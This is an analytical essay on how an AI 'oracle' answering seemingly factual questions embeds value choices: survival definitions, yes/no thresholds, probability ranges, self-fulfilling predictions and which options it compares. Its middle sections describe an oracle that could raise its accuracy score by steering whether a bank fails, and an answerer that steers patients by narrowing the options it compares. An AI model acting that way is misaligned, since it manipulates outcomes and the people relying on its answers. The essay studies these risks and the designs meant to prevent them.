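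The experiment did not include medical words or the question "Which is better?" with no kind of value named. A model that keeps every kind of value separate would still have to choose one to answer that question.

### Defining the terms first

The main reply is that the asker can define the terms before asking. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, defended a general version of this reply in 1961, as Alexandrova explains. He distinguished *appraising*, which is endorsing an ideal and judging whether something meets it, from *estimating*, which is judging how far something has the features an ideal calls for. Scientists can restrict themselves to estimating by making each mixed claim conditional. For example, "If better survival means more patients alive at five years, surgery has better survival" is true whatever anyone thinks of the definition.

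This works well for a patient who knows which date matters, and it can also work for one who is undecided. The undecided patient can ask at what ratio of *w*5 to *w*1 the better treatment changes, and the only true answer is 0.75. The patient then needs to know only whether the fifth year matters more or less than three-quarters as much as the first.

Alexandrova objects that Nagel's method only moves the value judgment to the choice of definition. Scientists could adopt the definition of the community they study, but its members disagree. They could report results for every definition, but the world's traditions contain too many, including one that defines well-being as knowledge of God. They could also leave definitions to philosophers or voters, but they would have to keep going back for instructions because value judgments recur at every stage of the research.

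The first difficulty is smaller for a single patient than for a science, since there is little doubt about whose view of the patient's life should count. The last difficulty remains, because someone must still decide whether to measure survival from diagnosis or from treatment, whether to count a death in a car crash, and how to group a patient who was due for surgery but became too ill to have it. Even a patient who has carefully specified "alive at five years" has answered none of these questions, and may not know they exist.

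The reply is weakest where a good definition requires knowledge that the asker lacks. A health official who wants to know whether a screening programme works might, to be precise, define "works" as "raises five-year survival". Downey (2025), in *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading*, suggests that this may be the most misleading statistic in medicine, and gives the example of a cancer with five-year survival of 91% among patients diagnosed early and 16% among those diagnosed late. This difference does not show that earlier diagnosis would save most of the second group.

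Someone who will die of the cancer at 70 whatever doctors do counts as dead within five years if symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, but as a five-year survivor if screening finds the tumour at 64. Screening could therefore raise five-year survival without prolonging any lives, and an oracle could truthfully tell the official that it works. Specialists disagree about what such figures show. *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?* (Lichtenberg, 2010) re-examined the question with American and Australian data after earlier investigators had argued that rising survival was not evidence of better prevention, screening or therapy.

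The patient choosing between surgery and radiation doesn't have this problem, provided that time is counted from the same point for both treatments. So the same measure can be sound for one question and badly misleading for another, and telling which requires knowing how the measure works.

The official could ask the oracle what five-year survival leaves out, which is a factual question, and then choose a better measure, such as deaths from the cancer per 100,000 people. That keeps the choice with the official, but only if they suspect a problem and have time to pursue it. An official in a hurry will ask "Which measure should I use?" and leave the choice to the oracle. The precise question that follows gives the oracle nothing to choose only because it has already chosen the measure.

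Refusing the oracle's help with definitions is not always wise, either. Alexandrova argues that knowing facts can improve value judgments. Her example is developmental psychologists, who regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they know how institutions harm orphans. A very knowledgeable oracle might likewise have a better definition of "healthy" than the asker. An asker who insists on their own definition stays in control but may end up with a worse measure of what they care about.

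For science, Alexandrova recommends stating the value assumptions openly, checking whether disagreement about them would change the result, and consulting the people affected. Alexandrova's later summary of this work, *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, likewise says that the legitimacy of a measure used for many people depends on openness and on including those people, not on finding the one true theory of well-being.

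The check for disagreement is especially useful to a single asker, because it can show that a term needs no further definition. Sommers and Zeckhauser explain that preferences don't affect the choice when one treatment offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching some. *Surgery Versus Radiation for Stage 1A NSCLC in Nonagenarians*, a study of early lung cancer in people aged 90 or over, comes close to such a case. Survival after surgery was 86.9%, 63.9%, 38.3% and 12.8% at one, three, five and ten years, against 82.7%, 45.6%, 23.2% and 3.8% after radiation. The surgery group had better survival at all four dates, so an asker choosing among them would get the same answer to which group did better. Surgeons may have operated on the fitter patients, though, so the operation may explain only part of the difference.

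The patient's two treatments fail this check. If deaths are spread evenly between the first and fifth years, the survival curves cross at about 2.7 years. Survival is higher with radiation before that point and with surgery after it.

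## Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no

A patient who has settled on a measure may still need a fact that the oracle can't be sure of. Suppose the patient cares most about being alive at five years and so leans towards surgery. An operation can remove the whole cancer only if it has not spread, so the patient asks, "Is my cancer still confined to the lung?" The oracle now has the patient's scans as well as the survival figures, and it agrees with the patient on what "confined" means. Given the scans, the probability that the cancer has not spread is 75%. The patient will book surgery after a "yes" and radiation after a "no".

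This question has only one true answer, but the oracle doesn't know which it is. If it has to say "yes" or "no", it needs a *threshold*, a probability above which it says "yes". It can use the scans to estimate how probable it is that the cancer is confined, but not to set the threshold.

### Why a "yes" needs a judgment about mistakes

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. The classic argument that this risk brings values into science comes from Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner thought that earlier arguments for the same conclusion were weak. They had pointed out that people must value science to do it at all, that they choose which problems to study, and that scientists have human biases. Critics could answer that such choices come before the scientific work, and that biases are faults in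 it. Rudner's own argument is about the work itself:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job.

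For example, people should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

Most of the later dispute is about the first step, since it isn't obvious that scientists have to accept anything. But an oracle allowed to answer only "yes" or "no" must accept one or the other.

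The threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the true answer is "yes". Let *a* be the cost of a wrong yes, which here means a dangerous operation that can't remove all of the cancer, and let *b* be the cost of a wrong no, which here means missing the better chance of being alive at five years. A correct answer costs nothing. "Yes" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. "No" is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pb*. "Yes" is the better answer when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pb*, that is, when

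*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The threshold is therefore the harm of a wrong yes divided by the combined harm of a wrong yes and a wrong no. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and an oracle that puts the probability at 0.75 should say "yes". If a wrong yes is nine times worse, the threshold is 0.9, and the same oracle with the same scans should say "no". The patient who wants above all to live until a daughter's wedding next year might well consider an unnecessary operation that much worse than the opposite mistake.

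The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from an oracle's answer how it weighed the two possible mistakes. An oracle that says "yes" at a probability of 0.75 has treated a wrong yes as less than three times as bad as a wrong no, whether or not anybody chose that weighting. A threshold of 0.5 is right only for people who mind both mistakes equally, even though it looks neutral.

Letting the oracle answer "unknown" helps, but the patient may then need more scans and lose time. Suppose the harm is 1 for a wrong "no", 9 for a wrong "yes" and 0.5 for "unknown". To minimize expected harm, the oracle should answer "yes" when the probability of yes is above about 0.94, "no" when it is below 0.5 and "unknown" in between. It now has two thresholds instead of one, and both depend on how bad the patient considers each outcome.

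People often leave such settings to convention. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) writes that medical trials usually allow a 5% chance of finding a difference between two treatments when there is none, and a 10–20% chance of missing a real one. The theory behind these tests gives no reason why a doctor who cares about patients should accept a higher chance of one error than of the other. It also doesn't account for how much worse off each error would leave patients.

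### Leaving the threshold to the asker

The obvious remedy is for the oracle to give only a probability, such as 75%. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey 1956) proposed the same remedy for scientists. Suppose a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, which makes it fairly probable that the whole batch is safe. That probability might be high enough for a vet to give the vaccine to a pet monkey, but not for a physician to give it to a child. The hypothesis "This vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive it.

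No single verdict on the vaccine can suit both the physician and the vet. If scientists always used the strictest threshold, the vet would reject a vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let the physician and the vet each weigh how bad a mistake would be.

When an oracle has many askers, asking for a probability is a strong defence of the clean division between the oracle's facts and the asker's ends. The oracle can tell two patients with the same scans "75%" without weighing anything for either of them. The patient whose threshold for surgery is 50% will then book surgery, while the one whose threshold is 90% will book radiation.

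Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to state that the probability is 0.75 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.75, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. He conceded that his own view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that it looked nothing like ordinary science, where books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities. He thought these difficulties might be fatal to his view but could not make Rudner's tenable.

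Both seem partly right about an oracle. It can calculate and report a probability without first deciding that the number is close enough to the truth. But somebody has decided how long the calculation should run, which records it should use and how many digits it should show, and those decisions can depend on how much an error would matter.

Rounding a probability affects far fewer askers than giving a yes or no does. Suppose the evidence supports 0.75 and the oracle rounds it to 0.8. This changes the decision only for askers whose threshold for acting lies between those two numbers. If the oracle says "yes" instead, it misdirects every asker with a threshold above 0.75 who acts on that answer. If askers' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding would misdirect 5% of them and the "yes" would misdirect 25%.

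The asker also has to turn the probability into a decision. Jeffrey remarks that a skater who is unsure of the ice can't arrange to fall in only part way. Similarly, a patient who is told "75%" can't have 75% of an operation, so somebody has to set a threshold for operating. A patient who responds by asking "So is that a yes?" is leaving that threshold to the oracle.

A better follow-up for patients who don't know their own threshold is to ask how many times worse a wrong yes would have to be than a wrong no before radiation became the better choice. At 75%, the only correct answer is three times. The patient then has to judge only whether an unnecessary operation would be more or less than three times as bad as a missed chance of surgery.

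### Believing something without acting on it

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought scientists could accept hypotheses after all. His *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. A person who wants to know the truth can accept a hypothesis without committing to act on it whatever the stakes. Accepting it still requires a threshold, because the person must decide how much risk of error to run for the sake of having an answer. But that threshold can come from the aims of inquiry rather than from what anyone will do with the result, and everyone who follows the same scientific standards can share it.

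When people talk about evidence, they naturally separate believing a claim from being willing to act on it. A doctor can sensibly say, "I believe it hasn't spread, but I wouldn't operate on that basis." If the oracle's "yes" expresses only the belief, its builders can choose a threshold for saying "yes" without guessing what patients care about.

But the patient was going to book surgery after a "yes". When someone acts on the answer like this, a threshold chosen for inquiry also serves as the threshold for the decision, and it may be the wrong one. Levi's distinction helps only askers who know that a "yes" is about belief, and they would need the probability to decide what to do. So the distinction supports Jeffrey's advice to report a number, at least when the asker is about to act.

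### Judgments inside the number

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, revived the argument from inductive risk in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research. One of her examples, which Manski quotes, is testing dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, on animals. A lenient standard of statistical significance produces too many false positives, which make dioxins look more harmful than they are and lead to too much regulation, while a strict standard produces too many false negatives and leads to too little regulation.

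Douglas also discussed how researchers record evidence. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers years apart disagreed about how many rats had tumours. They had to decide yes or no on each doubtful slide before anyone could calculate anything, and a pathologist who feared missing a cancer more than raising a false alarm had a reason to record more tumours.

The patient's 75% could contain judgments of this kind. Suppose the oracle learned to read scans from old records in which radiologists had marked each cancer as confined or spread. If the radiologists preferred to err on the side of "spread", too many cancers in the records are marked that way, and the oracle will give this patient too low a figure. The patient can choose any threshold but can't correct for a bias they don't know about.

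Some philosophers still defend value-free advice. In *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013), Gregor Betz argued that advisers can hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. If "75%" is open to dispute, the adviser can say "between 60% and 90%", and if that range is certain enough for every practical purpose, nobody has to weigh the consequences of error. Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga, in *Sisyphean science* (2023), accepted that science can't be completely free of values but argued that scientists should still get as close as they can. Philosophers who defend the ideal are probably in the minority. Manski quotes a 2022 article in which Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt describe the debate as largely over because philosophers increasingly accept that values are part of the core of scientific inquiry.

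These philosophers are arguing about whether the oracle's number is entirely free of values, but a patient only needs the value judgments in it to be too small to change the decision. The oracle can show whether they are by giving a range. A range of 60% to 90% settles the decision for a patient whose threshold is 50% or 95%. It doesn't settle it for a patient whose threshold is 80%, but that patient learns that the evidence isn't enough to decide.

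### Reporting a range

Sometimes no amount of data determines a single figure. Manski, an economist, recommends reporting every value that the data and some believable assumptions allow. He criticises philosophers, including Rudner, for thinking that scientists must accept one hypothesis and reject the others. That criticism doesn't quite fit the whole debate, since Jeffrey rejected the same idea seventy years earlier. But Jeffrey's alternative was a single probability, which may be more precise than the data support.

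Missing data are the simplest case. Suppose researchers follow 100 surgery patients and know that 34 are alive at five years and 51 are dead, but have lost touch with the other 15. Between 34 and 49 patients are alive. If they know that 22 of 100 radiation patients are alive and have lost touch with another 15, the range for radiation is 22 to 37. Following more patients will not narrow either range in percentage terms if the same share goes missing.

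Researchers often get a single figure by assuming that the patients they lost track of did as well on average as the ones they followed. That gives 40% for surgery and about 26% for radiation, which clearly favors surgery. But patients may drop out because they are too ill to return, or because they feel well and see no need to. Without the assumption, the ranges overlap, so radiation could be slightly better.

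Other assumptions can narrow a range with less loss of credibility. In an example from Manski, three doctors' records put the chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If we assume patients do equally well under all three, the chance must lie in all three ranges, which leaves only 0.5 to 0.6. Stronger assumptions still make a conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

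An oracle that reports a range has still chosen which assumptions to make. It could avoid choosing for the asker by giving a range for each set of assumptions, as long as there are few enough sets for the asker to read.

The asker must also decide what to do when ranges overlap. Manski favours *minimax regret*, which picks the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. With the ranges above, a patient who has surgery loses at most 3 percentage points, if surgery is at 34% and radiation at 37%. A patient who has radiation could lose up to 27, if surgery is at 49% and radiation at 22%. The rule therefore picks surgery. Someone who cares more about the worst result than about regret might instead pick the treatment with the higher minimum. Here that is also surgery, but the two rules can give different answers, so an oracle that turned the ranges into a recommendation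 would have to choose a rule.

### When present models guess

Existing language models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions on subjects such as health, law, business and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 100% means that every response that wasn't correct was a wrong answer.

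Around the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Later that month, OpenAI released two models with much higher rates, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra still answered a larger share of the questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

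The firm's other figures show what is at stake in this setting. It calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon first on this test in October. Carbon's net score was 54, and Claude Fable 5.1, which then had the most right answers, scored 46. One can work out the rest from the published rates:

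| Of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 5 | about 36 |

Fable gave about nine more right answers than Carbon, but also about seventeen more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Otherwise, Carbon is better. Someone looking for ideas to check later might prefer Fable, while a patient who will act on the answer might prefer Carbon.

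A model that answers only when it is very confident makes few mistakes, but it also withholds answers that would have been right. If a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*c*, the model should answer when its confidence is above *c*/(1 + *c*). The net score sets *c* to 1, so it rewards answering at any confidence above 50%. A test that counted only right answers would set *c* to 0 and reward guessing every time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5% in the firm's overall index. A developer who trains a model to do well on any of these tests adopts a view of how bad mistakes are, and the model's users inherit it.

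A model may answer wrongly because it is willing to guess or because it is mistakenly sure it knows. The hallucination rate counts both kinds of error, so it doesn't measure the model's threshold for answering alone. An asker might try to take back control by saying, "Answer only if you are at least 90% sure." That should work on a model that knows it is guessing, but it will do little if the model is overconfident. Asking for a probability will do little in that case either, because the model will report its mistaken confidence.

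### Answers that come true because people hear them

Reporting a probability leaves the threshold to the asker only if the probability doesn't depend on the report. The oracle's answer doesn't affect whether the patient's cancer has spread. But suppose a regulator asks an oracle for the risk that a certain bank will fail this year, and the answer will be public. If the oracle announces a risk below 30%, depositors stay calm and the true risk is 5%. If it announces 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true risk is 90%.

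An oracle asked for the probability that the bank will fail could accurately answer either 5% or 90%. No other number would be accurate, because the announcement itself affects the risk. Announcing 20% would make the risk 5%, for example, and announcing 50% would make it 90%. Although the question is narrow and asks only for a number, the oracle chooses whether the bank will probably survive when it chooses between the two accurate answers.

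These are *self-fulfilling answers*, predictions that come true partly because somebody announced them. They can arise in the patient's case too. If an undecided patient asks "Which treatment will I end up having?" and goes along with the reply, either "surgery" or "radiation" would turn out to be true if given as the answer.

Having the oracle say "5%" to save the bank depends on a view about what should happen, and a regulator who thought the bank was badly run might prefer it to close before it took in more deposits. Telling the oracle simply to be accurate doesn't remove the choice. A common way to score a probability is to penalise the square of its distance from the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. When the announced probability *p* is correct, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.0475 for 5% and 0.09 for 90%, so an oracle that took account of its own influence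 would score better by saving the bank. But if a run meant a 99% chance of failure, the average penalty for announcing 99% would be only 0.0099, and the oracle would score better by ruining the bank. The score favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, a criterion the regulator didn't choose.

One design avoids this by having the oracle predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this design the *counterfactual oracle*. The oracle is rewarded for accuracy only on the rare occasions when a random process hides its answer from everyone and an automatic system checks it later.

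The oracle then gains nothing by influencing people, but its answers can be wrong when people do read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, it made 7.8. With training, the network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for those that people saw. For each company, one public prediction would have been right (10.5 in this example), so an oracle could have allowed for its own influence without choosing between outcomes. The bank example is harder because two public predictions would be right.

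For the bank, a counterfactual oracle reports the risk that would exist if it gave no answer. If that risk is 20%, it announces 20%, the depositors stay calm and the true risk falls to 5%. If it is 40%, the announcement starts a run. The oracle hasn't chosen either outcome, but the regulator gets a false number and the bank may fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict these oracles to questions that an automatic system can score when the answer stays hidden. If the question is whether a treatment works, for instance, somebody would have to try the treatment whenever the answer was hidden. For oracles whose answers people always see, they advise against questions where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely.

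### Announcing a set of numbers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone reading it knows it has been read. Heitzig sees a danger in letting the oracle pick among several answers that would each come true, but accepts that answers influence people, since people consult oracles to be influenced by what they learn. This is close to the distinction between influencing an end and being left to choose it.

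Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to announce a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. Let *f*(*C*) be the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set *C*. If the oracle announces the empty set, ∅, it has in effect declined to answer, so *f*(∅) is the probability after silence. Heitzig calls a set *strongly self-consistent* if

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

Here *C*′ is any subset of *C*, including the empty set and *C* itself. Suppose the oracle announces *C* and people act as if it had announced only *C*′. The equation requires *C* to contain exactly the probabilities that could result, so the answer stays true however people narrow it down.

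Heitzig proves that such a set always exists and that there is a smallest one, contained in all the others. The oracle should announce the smallest. The proof uses the operation that turns a set *C* into the set of all probabilities that could result from its parts. Enlarging *C* can only enlarge the result, because the larger set has all the old parts and some new ones. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that for any operation of this kind, there is a smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. The smallest set is never empty, because it contains the event's probability if the oracle says nothing. If announcements make no difference to the event, it contains only the ordinary probability.

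Suppose that silence leaves the risk at 20% and that depositors react to the highest number they hear. The set for the bank must then contain 20%. Announcing 20% would make the risk 5%, so the set must also contain 5%. Announcing 5%, or both numbers, would also make the risk 5%, so nothing more is needed. The oracle announces "5% or 20%", the depositors stay calm, and the true risk is 5%. If silence leaves the risk at 40%, the same steps give "40% or 90%", which starts a run.

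Heitzig proves a similar pattern for answers that must be intervals. The smallest interval runs from the probability if the oracle says nothing to the self-fulfilling value that someone would reach by asking repeatedly, each time taking the last answer into account. The theorem assumes that reactions change smoothly, that a higher announcement never lowers the true probability, and that announcing a range never produces a result outside those its individual values would produce. The depositors' sudden panic at 30% breaks the first assumption, although the bank's answers happen to fit the pattern.

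The choice now passes from the oracle to the person who writes the rule. The smallest set can leave out some self-fulfilling answers, as "5% or 20%" leaves out 90%. Heitzig therefore also describes a more even-handed rule, which gives the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes the probability after silence and every number that would come true if announced on its own. For the bank, that set is "5%, 20% or 90%". Depositors who react to the highest number will then start a run, and the bank will probably fail. So a builder's choice of rule can decide whether the bank fails, perhaps years before anyone asks about it.

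Heitzig gives the example of a start-up whose investors read the oracle's answer. Announcing a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success would make that the actual chance, and if the oracle says nothing, the chance is 40%. The smallest set includes 10% but neither of the higher numbers, while the even-handed one runs from 10% to 90%. If the founder hears that whole range, the chance of success ends up at about 41%. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. Both are fixed in advance, so people can inspect them. A regulator who understood the difference and picked one would have made the choice themselves, unlike a regulator who knew only that the oracle followed a neutral rule.

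Heitzig also leaves open how the oracle could learn *f*. It observes only what happens after the announcement it makes, not what would have happened after a different one. An oracle that has always calmed depositors has no direct evidence about what a warning would do, but the set it announces depends on its estimate of that effect.

The regulator could instead ask privately for *f* itself: "What would the risk be after each announcement you could make?" That question has one true answer, which is 5% after any figure below 30% and 90% after any other. The regulator would then know the bank's survival depends on what they publish, and would have to decide what to publish. But the undecided patient can't use this method to find out which treatment they will have. The oracle would reply, "Whichever one I name," and the patient would still have to choose.

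## Choosing which options are compared

The patient first asked about surgery and radiation, and the oracle has compared only those two so far. An answer's *option set* is the list of actions it compares. Suppose the oracle also has figures for a smaller operation that the patient has never heard of. The figures below for that operation are invented.

| Of 100 patients who have | Alive at one year | Alive at five years |
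|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 77 | 22 |
| The smaller operation | 76 | 32 |

For a patient who gives the first and fifth years equal weight, surgery scores 102, radiation 99 and the smaller operation 108. The smaller operation is best for anyone who gives the fifth year between a tenth and four times the weight of the first, which probably covers most patients. But a patient who asks only about surgery and radiation can get accurate figures for both and still choose a treatment that suits them less well than the smaller operation.

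### Seven or nothing

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents the classic model of this kind of power, based on local budget votes. An "agenda setter", such as a school board, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a legal rule sets the spending, perhaps at last year's level or at zero. The model assumes that the setter wants to spend as much as possible. The setter's motive needn't be selfish, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that the schools need the money.

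The same thing can happen to a single patient. Suppose a patient has had surgery and could now have several courses of a drug to stop the cancer coming back, but has had none so far. Given how they weigh a relapse against weeks of sickness, four courses would suit them best, and each course more or fewer than four makes things worse by the same amount. Having none is four courses too few, so the patient would accept any number up to eight instead, although they would be indifferent between eight and none.

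An answerer that favours seven courses can now choose to compare seven only with none. Seven is three away from the patient's ideal of four, and none is four away, so "Seven courses would suit you better than none" is true, and the patient has seven. If the patient can add four to the list, four beats seven and the answerer loses this power.

How far the answerer can push depends on what the patient would get otherwise. A patient who would have *q* courses anyway, where *q* is less than 4, will accept at most 8 − *q*. With two courses guaranteed, the patient refuses anything above six, and with four guaranteed, the patient refuses any other number. Romer and Rosenthal prove the general version for voters. When the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further never reduces the budget that the setter can get approved, and may raise it. They also show that most voters can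 be better off if the board may raise some tax without asking them, because the board can then no longer threaten them with having no schools. This is worrying for medicine, where the fallback may be death from an untreated cancer, because the patients with the most to lose by refusing are the easiest to steer.

This can happen even if the oracle doesn't want anything. An oracle that learned from records in which patients had either seven courses or none might compare only those two options, and the patient would still end up with seven.

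Voters have no right to propose a budget, even if they know exactly which one they want, whereas the patient may ask about any number of courses but must first realise that the number can vary. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to the lack of competing proposals. A doctor or a second oracle could offer the patient such proposals, unless they work from the same short list as the first oracle.

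When the asker is a group, the choice of comparisons can matter even if every option gets its turn. Suppose three members of a hospital committee rank the treatments like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgery | Radiation | Smaller operation |
| 2 | Radiation | Smaller operation | Surgery |
| 3 | Smaller operation | Surgery | Radiation |

The committee prefers surgery to radiation, radiation to the smaller operation, and the smaller operation to surgery, each by two votes to one. If it compares two treatments and then compares the winner with the third, the treatment left out of the first comparison always wins. An oracle that suggests which two to compare first therefore picks the result. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a body of theory in which an agenda setter has almost dictatorial influence over people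 who vote for what they prefer at each step. It argues that the setter's influence can remain large even when people vote strategically, if all the kinds of agenda that parliaments use are allowed. The order of comparisons doesn't change the result for a single patient with a consistent ranking, because their favourite wins every comparison it enters.

### Whether to mention the third treatment

Suppose the patient asks, "Which leaves more people alive at five years, surgery or radiation?" The only true answer is "surgery", but the oracle also has the figures for the smaller operation. If it leaves them out, the patient will choose between only two options. If it brings up unlisted options, it has to decide which ones. It could mention the smaller operation, a drug trial, a better hospital or no treatment, and which of these is worth the patient's attention depends on what the patient wants.

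An oracle that never volunteers options keeps to the patient's own list, although the patient may have copied that list from a leaflet or never meant it to be complete. It is also predictable, so a patient who knows how it behaves knows to ask what else there is. If an oracle sometimes volunteers options, its silence is harder to interpret, because the patient may take it to mean that nothing better exists.

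As a compromise, the oracle could add, "There are other treatments." That is nearly always true, so the patient would learn very little if the oracle always said it. If the oracle said it only when another treatment was worth considering, it would again have to judge what the patient considers worthwhile.

The dilemma is mildest when the unlisted option is better on every figure, for example if 78 people were alive one year after the smaller operation and 35 were alive after five. The oracle would still be assuming, if it mentioned this option, that nothing outside the table, such as pain or the distance to the hospital, matters enough to make the suggestion unwelcome.

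### Asking for every option above a standard

The patient can avoid much of this by asking for a complete list. The request "List every treatment that leaves at least 30 of 100 patients alive at five years" has only one true answer here, which is surgery and the smaller operation. In the drug example, the patient could ask for the relapse risk and weeks of sickness for each number of courses from none to eight, so that the answerer couldn't leave out the option of four courses.

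An instruction like this resolves the dilemma if the oracle can check the standard, the options are easy to count, and the list is short enough to read. Even then, the oracle has to decide whether surgery at five hospitals is one option or five, and whether to include a treatment available only abroad, only in a trial or only to people who can pay for it. It also has to decide how to handle a new treatment whose five-year survival could be anywhere from 20% to 45%. The patient can settle these questions in advance only if they think of them.

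A standard the patient chose can also remove a treatment without the patient realising it. Asking for 30 survivors at five years removes radiation, which might be the best treatment for someone who mainly wants to live through the next year. A safer instruction is to leave out a treatment only if another one does at least as well at both dates and better at one of them. All three treatments then stay on the list, and the patient doesn't have to set a cut-off before seeing any figures. But adding more measures, such as pain, cost and time in hospital, tends to lengthen the list until hardly anything is left out.

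### When the café has no iced tea

People face the same dilemma in ordinary conversation and usually decide by guessing why someone asked. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* recounts an experiment in which Clark asked liquor store employees whether a bottle of bourbon cost more than $5. Employees were more likely to give the price when the caller had said only that they wanted some bourbon, and more likely to say just "yes" or "no" when the caller had said they had $5 to spend.

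Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, studied what people add when the answer is "no". In one of their scenarios, a café has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" They analysed typed replies to such questions from 158 people. According to Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, 52% of the replies offered only the closest alternative (iced coffee in this scenario). Another 20% offered no alternative, 18% included a similar but less suitable option such as soda, and 10% listed every option. Almost nobody offered only the Chardonnay.

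A second experiment, with 119 people, kept the available options the same but changed the situation in which someone asked. People offered different things in different situations, so they weren't just naming whatever most resembled the missing item. In the 2025 paper, 50 other people explained why a reply like the iced coffee one was reasonable. About 43% of their explanations mentioned the customer's goals or wishes, and another 20% mentioned features that mattered for those goals.

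*Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) models this reasoning. The answerer considers several decision problems the asker might have, in roughly van Rooy's sense, and estimates how likely each is to prompt the question. Suppose half of all patients care mainly about the fifth year and half about the first. If 60% of the first group would ask "Which has better survival?" but only 20% of the second group would, then a patient who asks it has a 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% chance of caring mainly about the fifth year. An oracle that acted on this estimate would suggest treatments with good long-term results, which would serve the wrong end for one asker in four.

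Such guesses can easily go wrong because people can ask the same question for many purposes. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 35 people what a questioner might be after, 35% of the suggestions were about getting the item and 17% were about general information. Another 42% were more specific, often involving details such as getting the item for a friend.

The language models of 2023 were much less selective than people. In the second experiment, GPT-3 listed every option in 42% of its replies, compared with 3% for people, and offered only the most suitable one in 6%, compared with 33% for people. After seeing one example of a good reply, it offered only the most suitable option in 54% of replies. In the 2025 paper, the small open model Qwen-2.5 still tended to list everything when it answered by itself, but did so less when a program split the task into steps such as rating how useful each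 option would be. These models are now old. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of a different task, found that models acting as tutors step in earlier and more often than people do, and tend to give complete solutions where people give hints.

The researchers treat a full list as a failure to pick out what is relevant. But for someone who wants to choose their own ends, GPT-3's clumsy list of three drinks was better than the human reply, because it didn't depend on a guess about what the customer wanted. Training a model to answer more like a person would make it better at everyday conversation, but would also teach it to leave options out.

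### Questions the assistant asks back

The system could ask the patient what matters to them instead of guessing. That goes slightly beyond an oracle's job of answering questions, but many current assistants do it. However, the assistant's questions can also narrow the list of options.

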